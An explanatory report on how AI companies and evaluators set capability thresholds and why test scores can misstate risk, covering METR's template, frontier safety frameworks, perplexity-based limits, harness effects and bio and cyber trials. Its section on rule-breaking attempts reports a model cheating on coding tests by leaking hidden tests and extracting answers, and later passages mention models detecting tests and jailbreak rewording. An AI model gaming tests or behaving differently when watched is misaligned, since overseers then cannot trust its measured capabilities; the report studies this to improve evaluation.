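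The first inference holds only if the model really cannot do the task. A model may fail because the testers wrote a poor prompt or gave it no tools, and a more determined user might get a better result. The METR template therefore requires elicitation, which means working to bring out what a model can do. Testers must try as hard as a malicious actor with the full weights and code would. They may fine-tune the model on harmful tasks, connect it to whatever tools help most, or run several copies together.

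METR also sometimes allows a company to infer that its model lacks the capability if an earlier evaluation found that a generally stronger model lacked it. This inference takes little effort and is often reasonable, but it is unsafe for a model with unusual training, such as one trained heavily on protein sequences.

Showing that a model has a capability requires a test closer to the scenario. In one design from the template, people with technical training but no relevant expertise attempt safe tasks that use the same skills as weapons work, some with the model's help and some without. If 4 of 40 people succeeded using ordinary internet searches and 12 of 40 succeeded with the model, that would be fairly good evidence that the model helps, because the trial measures what people achieved and not only what the model wrote. Such a trial takes weeks and costs much more than a benchmark. It also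 leaves out the dangerous parts of the work, so someone still has to judge whether success at the safe tasks would carry over to them.

A company can publish one score for ruling out a capability and a higher one for identifying it. The template calls the lower score an early warning threshold. If a model scores below it, the company is confident that the model lacks the capability. The higher score, called a hazardous capability indicator, is the company's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. If the warning threshold were 40% and the indicator 75%, a score of 55% would be too high to rule out the capability but lower than the company expects from a model that has it.

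What happens to that model depends on the policy's default, which can matter more than either number. Under METR's template, the company must add the safeguards unless it has reasonably strong evidence that the capability is absent, and it must halt development and deployment if it cannot add them yet. If the policy instead required safeguards only once testers had demonstrated the capability, the company could release the same model on the same evidence.

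Tests that rule capabilities out also stop being useful as models improve. Once a model passes every prerequisite task that is quick to run, the company can no longer use those tasks to show that the model is safe. It must then find harder tasks, run human trials or assume that the capability is present.

### Numerical cut-offs

The simplest way to turn scores into tiers is to set numerical cutoffs. METR's template does this for companies whose models are well behind the frontier and that want an inexpensive way to confirm it. A company may treat its model as safe to develop and release, with respect to catastrophic risks, if the model scores below every listed figure on two groups of benchmarks. One group covers general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the other covers skills related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The company must also not have trained the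 model specially on chemical or biological data.

METR left the cut-offs blank for each company to fill in and advised setting them well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. The reference scores it gave are now useful mainly as an illustration. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding the mistake in a protocol, experts averaged 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%.

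Suppose a company had set cut-offs of 60% on ProtocolQA and 15% on BioLP-Bench. GPT-4o would have scored below the first but above the second. It would therefore have crossed the threshold, because a model must score below every cut-off to stay under it. Adding a benchmark can only make the rule stricter, so a company that is unsure which test matters can include several, though this will produce more false alarms.

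A cut-off is also incomplete without a stated testing method. GPT-4o's 57.4% came from asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer, while its 20% came from single attempts. If the rule leaves the method open, the company could choose one after seeing which gives the lower score.

A model that crosses one of these lines gets a fuller evaluation, and the company must apply safeguards if it cannot then rule out a dangerous capability. The company repeats the evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so efficiency improvements increase it. An outside organisation reviews the report and makes the final decision on which capabilities the company has ruled out.

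xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, put numbers at the other end of the chain. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, examined the company's 2025 policy, which set two limits for releasing a model. A model with dangerous capabilities had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model treats as true and then checks whether it contradicts this under pressure. xAI has since revised the policy more than once, and xAI (2026) put the latest version into effect on June 30, so the two limits illustrate a design and may not be the company's present rules.

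These limits measure behaviour. A model that knew how to make a nerve agent could meet the first limit by refusing to explain, while an incompetent model that answered every query with nonsense would fail it. The limit is therefore useful only alongside a test of capability. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of measurement. One part covers behaviour related to malicious use and loss of control, and another covers capabilities in weapons-related science, cyberattacks and manipulation.

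One objection in the critique is that xAI did not specify whether the 1-in-20 limit included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. This matters because a user can keep rewording a refused question. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and a well-trained model may refuse every rewording. But an average over plain questions does not show whether a model always refuses some requests or occasionally answers any of them.

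xAI's limit of 50% dishonest answers on MASK is hard to connect to any harm scenario. It would allow a model that answered dishonestly 49% of the time, and the amount of harm that would follow gives no obvious reason to choose 50% over 20% or 70%.

Another difficulty emerged in the policy's first applications, where the fixed limit did not settle a release decision. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, it wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concern because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. xAI would not have needed that explanation if the model had been comfortably under the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit had no exception for a model's intended use. The company may have had a good reason to treat a programming tool differently, but a tool that writes and runs code seems an odd case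 for relaxing a test meant to address loss of control.

### Described capability levels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe dangerous capabilities in words and judge from many tests whether a model has them. The definitions below cover biological and chemical weapons and paraphrase OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

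| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Give someone with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production process through connected equipment without a human |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential |
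| Anthropic: CB-2 | Significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind: first critical capability level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI has similar levels for other dangers. A model is High for cyberattacks if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting valuable software flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

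Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general release of a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. Anthropic has responded to CB-1, one of its threat models for chemical and biological weapons, with classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger protection for the model's weights.

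The definitions specify who receives help, how much, and with what kind of weapon. Anthropic's two levels differ in both the type of user and the type of weapon, so a higher score on laboratory questions alone does not move a model from CB-1 to CB-2. Testers would need evidence about designing a new weapon, and perhaps a trial with experts in place of novices. OpenAI's two levels differ in a similar way.

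OpenAI's definitions also compare a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model still counts as High after other companies have released equally helpful ones. This prevents small risks from accumulating, as they can under a test of marginal risk.

Suppose a model beats experts at finding faults in protocols, a small trial shows little benefit to novices, and two of five specialists who tried to misuse the model think it would help an attacker. METR's pre-frontier rule would send the model for further study because of its score on the protocol test. If a level is described in words instead, the company must weigh the results. It might conclude that the trial was too small to detect the benefit, or that the benchmark rewards knowledge that novices can't apply. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation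 to the company's leadership, which decides.

This approach adapts better to new evidence, because a company can replace an obsolete benchmark without changing the level and can still count a result that no one anticipated. But outsiders find the decision hard to check. Honest reviewers can disagree about how to apply words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and the company that makes the judgement also earns money from the release. A company that cannot decide may apply the higher level as a precaution, which is itself a kind of departure.

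Companies can use numbers and descriptions together. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on particular tests to warn it before a model reaches a critical capability level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. That result prompted a closer look, and people then judged the evidence. This is probably better for outsiders than a description alone if the company publishes the alert threshold before it runs the test, because they can then at least verify that the closer look was due.

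### Relative cut-offs

A third design compares a model with other models. The Frontier Model Forum defines frontier models as those better than every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines them as those no more than a year behind the best.

Suppose everyone accepts an index on which the best model in wide use scores 60 in January 2026. Under the Forum's definition, a model released in January 2027 is a frontier model if it scores above 60, no matter how far the leading models have advanced by then. Although the cut-off moves, developers know its value a year ahead.

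The two definitions give different results if progress stops. If no better model appears for a year, the leading model will have been in wide use for 12 months and nothing will outperform it. The Forum's definition then covers no models, while the other still covers the leader. This difference used to have little practical importance, but it would matter if companies agreed to slow development and a rule still relied on the Forum's wording.

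A cut-off set relative to other models is suited to finding unexpected abilities, because new abilities often appear first in the most capable models. It is poorly suited to containing a known danger, because a model that can help a novice obtain a pathogen leaves the frontier class once others overtake it, even though its abilities haven't changed. A harmless model would also count as frontier if all the others were weaker.

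The design also depends on a common measure for comparing models, but two models can each lead on different benchmarks, and a specialised model can be years behind on a general index while leading in one dangerous field. Companies partly avoid this problem by using general ability only to choose which models to examine. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge and leaves other models to the company's ordinary AI governance. METR's template uses general cut-offs for the same purpose. These began as a comparison with the best models of early 2024, but they do not rise as the frontier advances.

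### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI proposed a measure that might serve as a common index. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on November 22, 2026, arguing that developers should track how well their models predict text and agree on limits based partly on that measure. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on the idea in a company statement eight days later.

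The measure is perplexity. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability that it assigned to each token that actually followed. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the standard formula, which has two stages:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

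perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the recorded probabilities. Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss. A small example with four tokens shows how it works.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to token 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability given to token 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probability given to token 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability given to token 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
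| Log-perplexity | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.19 |

Model A had a perplexity of about three, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time, and Model B had a perplexity of about two. Lower perplexity is better, so a model crosses a perplexity limit by scoring below it.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. His evidence is the order in which abilities appeared as OpenAI's scores fell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports those scores. OpenAI measured them on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. The middle column below converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean) for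 the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems |
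| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | OpenAI expects further abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear. He also thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, while auditing methods get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested.

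He therefore proposes limits that developers would commit not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, which is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They are of little use if that reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its decision. He wants an industry standard that specifies a first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, and eventually a framework for successive limits.

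OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first is to set evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers must demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. OpenAI wants to measure the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability.

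Unlike most of the company levels, the proposal would limit development as well as release. A company would have to show that it could monitor its next model before building it, even if it did not plan to release the model.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. "Monitorability" also needs a concrete test, which might require monitors to catch, say, 99 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers had induced a model to attempt, at a stated rate of false alarms. Without such a figure, a company could invent a new monitor, declare the milestone reached and continue.

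### What perplexity can and cannot measure

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute as a basis for thresholds. If better methods let a developer reach the same quality with a third of the computation, the model could drop below a compute threshold, but a perplexity limit would still apply because its score would not change. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but is not sure it is exactly the right metric.

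Developers can forecast a model's perplexity before a large training run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code, from which perplexity can be calculated, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A developer could therefore estimate in advance whether a model would cross a perplexity limit, but could not easily forecast its results on a test for help with weapons.

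Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Scores are hard to compare between laboratories because they use different test data and training mixtures. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses advances outside pre-training, especially longer reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because any text is partly unpredictable.

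Two laboratories' per-token scores may not be comparable even when they use the same text, because their models may divide it into different tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.95. The first has the better score per token. But its total loss for the file is 250 × 0.80 = 200, while the second model's is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the second model predicted the file better.

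Dividing the total by the length of the file removes this distortion. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte, which is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of bytes. In the example, the first model scores 0.289 and the second 0.274. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores could be compared directly because both companies use the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

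An industry standard would need a common test set too. OpenAI's internal code is a poor choice, since competitors would have to see it and might train on it, deliberately or by accident. A neutral body could hold the text and run the tests. The test set would also need text from more fields, because a score on code is weak evidence of what a model knows about biology.

Longer reasoning is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz observes that the perplexity scores in OpenAI's own graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after the first stage and from the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit well below GPT-4's score would have put GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the same tier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Training compute has a similar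 weakness, so combining the two measures would not fix it.

The limits are hard to space because the lowest achievable log-perplexity is unknown. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the remaining error if the minimum were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so equally spaced limits could provide less protection at the most dangerous stage.

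The pattern in the scores is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports concerns that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and that its shape may be partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts the latter. He accepts that OpenAI's models improved sharply in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, but points out that nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period. The lower score may have accompanied the improvement in mathematics without causing it. Researchers at Google DeepMind add, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, since a model can predict a common falsehood very well.

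A perplexity limit also skips the steps that connect a harm scenario to a safeguard. Nobody currently knows the score at which a model becomes able to help a novice make a weapon, so a limit of 0.70 would have no more connection to that harm than a limit of 0.72. The limit could still be a sensible place to stop and run the more specific tests, with their own cut-offs and safeguards, and it would catch efficient models that a compute filter misses. But it is a weak basis for deciding that a model on the permitted side is safe.

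Microsoft had published a score by the time Mowshowitz wrote, and he urged Anthropic and Google to do the same. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations. It may also have had a legal reason not to comment, since it had recently gone public and its communications were restricted until December 14. Mowshowitz thinks scores would be useful even before laboratories can compare them, because a sharp fall between one company's successive models would be a warning.

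## Why a test score can misstate risk

A release rule based on test scores depends on two inferences, one from the score to what the model can do, and another from that to the harm its release would cause. Better testing can correct many mistakes about capability, but it helps much less in predicting harm, which also depends on who uses the model, what obstacles they face and what they could do without it.

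*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the software around them. Test scores also depend on these, so the same model can score differently when they change.

### The test set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people who completed the same levels. The games do not test any dangerous skill, but they show how much the test set-up can affect a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day.

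The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of losing it. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

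| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A release rule that specified the reasoning effort but not the harness would have left the more important setting open.

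OpenAI had found a similar effect five weeks before Astra's launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings enabled. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

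Suppose a rule had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%. Astra would have needed them based on its Provider Adapter score of 99.9%, but not based on its Standard harness score of 62.7%. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to that decision, because people who use the model through OpenAI's products get the same features. The Standard harness is better suited to a cut-off that compares models from different companies, because it tests them all in the same way. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

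A limit on computation can hide ability in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives each model at most 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cyber tests, to compare results over several years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that results under this cap understate what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

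### Attempts that break the rules

Testers also have to decide which attempts count as successes. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

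METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

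METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with an invented rule that requires stronger safeguards at 15 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Against a 15-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but the interval extends above |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but the interval extends below |
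| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could also have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval became so wide.

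A rule based only on the estimate would depend on a scoring choice that its drafters may never have considered. Using the confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, makes the result less arbitrary, but the result then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is below 15 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol needs the safeguards under all three methods, because even the lowest interval reaches 40 hours. If a regulator must show that the model is above 15 hours, the regulator fails under the first two methods, whose intervals start at 5 and 13 hours.

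METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

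Chance alone can place two similar models on opposite sides of a threshold. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. A 70% cut-off would put them in different tiers.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI used the benchmark to track progress under its Preparedness Framework.

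OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

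That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved every sound problem and failed all of these would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so they had little room left to raise their scores honestly.

Models could also score higher without becoming better programmers, because the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If a rule had set its cut-off at 85%, a very capable model that had never seen the answers might have scored below it, while a weaker one that had memorized them scored above it.

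OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the first count and 482 by the second. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second.

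Some of these passes may reflect lucky guesses about unstated requirements, and others lax tests that accept incomplete solutions. Engineers chose lax tests as the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

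Since strict tests lower scores and lax tests raise them, a regulator cannot correct scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. In a test meant to rule out a dangerous skill, overly strict grading can let a dangerous model through, while leaked answers mostly cause false alarms. The audits suggest that a benchmark needs to be checked before a legal duty depends on it, especially since three experts had already reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified. However, the audits concern programming and do not show that biology or cyber tests have as many faults.

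A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This could make a capable model look weak or a badly behaved one look safe, and repeating the test would not reveal the error. METR, which saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, would therefore not necessarily be reassured if a future model showed much less misconduct. It would want access to the developer's internal systems to check whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

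### A laboratory trial with novices

Even an accurate score may be weak evidence about harm. By 2025, language models had begun to outperform experts on benchmarks of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helps beginners do laboratory work.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that use many of the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and the staff who judged the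 results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

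The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A company whose policy defined substantial help as doubling a novice's chances could not tell from this result whether the models gave such help.

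Other measurements point to a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is better evidence of some help than the main result is, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

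The trial is a poor guide to how much current models help. Most participants' work relied on models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a stronger model could avoid. Physical skill was also an obstacle, and improvements in a model's written answers may help less with that. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants also had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined attacker would probably learn to use the model better.

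The researchers caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It does establish that AI with expert-level benchmark scores did not greatly increase the number of novices who finished. To claim that its newest model gives little help, or a lot, a company would need to run a new trial of that model with either more participants or tasks that more of them can complete.

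### A simulated attack without defenders

In cybersecurity, testers can watch a model carry out most of an attack by itself, so they don't have to guess how well a person would follow its advice. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

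A test result can go out of date before a company gives its model a new name. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done, so the improvement is probably real.

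The simulation makes the attack easier in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, the network lacks common defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but AISI does not know whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

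Risk depends on the target as well as the model's ability, so a score of 3 out of 10 in a simulation doesn't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. The same model might do about as well against a hospital with old software and no security staff as it did in the simulation, but it might trigger an alarm at the third step against a bank.

Ordinary defences do not necessarily close the gap, however. In a separate exercise, AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of one of its own systems, with the same defences as the real one. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. The simulated attack may overstate the danger to a well-protected organisation but describe the danger to many others fairly well.

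Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch, as Epoch AI notes in its review of the evidence. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is less informative about whether the capability is dangerous. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some attackers, others may have needed more time, and a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about such a rare event.

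### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic has released what it describes as one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5, the public version, for topics such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 either refuses a flagged request or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic did not design Mythos 5 to be safe for general use. The company kept this arrangement for the successors it released in September, which its *System Card* (2026) again describes as one model with different levels of safeguards.

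A capability threshold puts both versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same tier because they can do the same things. A limit on risk might treat them differently. Fable 5 has many more users, some of whom will want to misuse it, but its classifiers should keep most of those people from getting the most dangerous help. Mythos 5 lacks those restrictions, so its risk depends much more on who has access.

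The two versions also need different tests. Tests of Mythos 5 measure what the model can do, while tests of Fable 5 measure how much of this an ordinary user can obtain, including by rewording requests that the classifiers block. A low biology score for Fable 5 could mean only that the classifiers worked. Some results do apply to both versions. For example, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as prone to deception as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and one without guardrails.

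The distinction between the two versions holds only while the weights are secure. Someone who stole them would have the model without the classifiers, whichever version the company had offered that person. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues more broadly that risk arises from software, hardware and a company's governance together, so tests of a model in isolation cannot support every claim about its safety.

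Errors in testing are more serious when a developer publishes a model's weights, because no one can recall them. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games by changing two settings, without further training. If users found a similar improvement in a model's ability to attack networks, a developer hosting the model could restrict access or add a classifier, but one that had published the weights could only warn people. The same score should therefore justify less confidence when the developer plans to release the weights.

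### What others can already use

Risk also depends on what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. These include open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company's safeguards. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of capability, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

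The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A regulator who applied the general four-month figure to cyberattacks would assume that a capability was freely available two or three months before it was.

Suppose two companies ask to release closed models with weak safeguards. One model is as good at cyberattacks as an open-weight model that has been available for three months. Releasing it would add little risk, since attackers can already download an equivalent. The other model is at the frontier, and releasing it would give attackers its capabilities roughly half a year before an open-weight equivalent became available. The same harmful success would count against both models in a test, but only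 blocking the second release would give defenders much more time to repair their systems.

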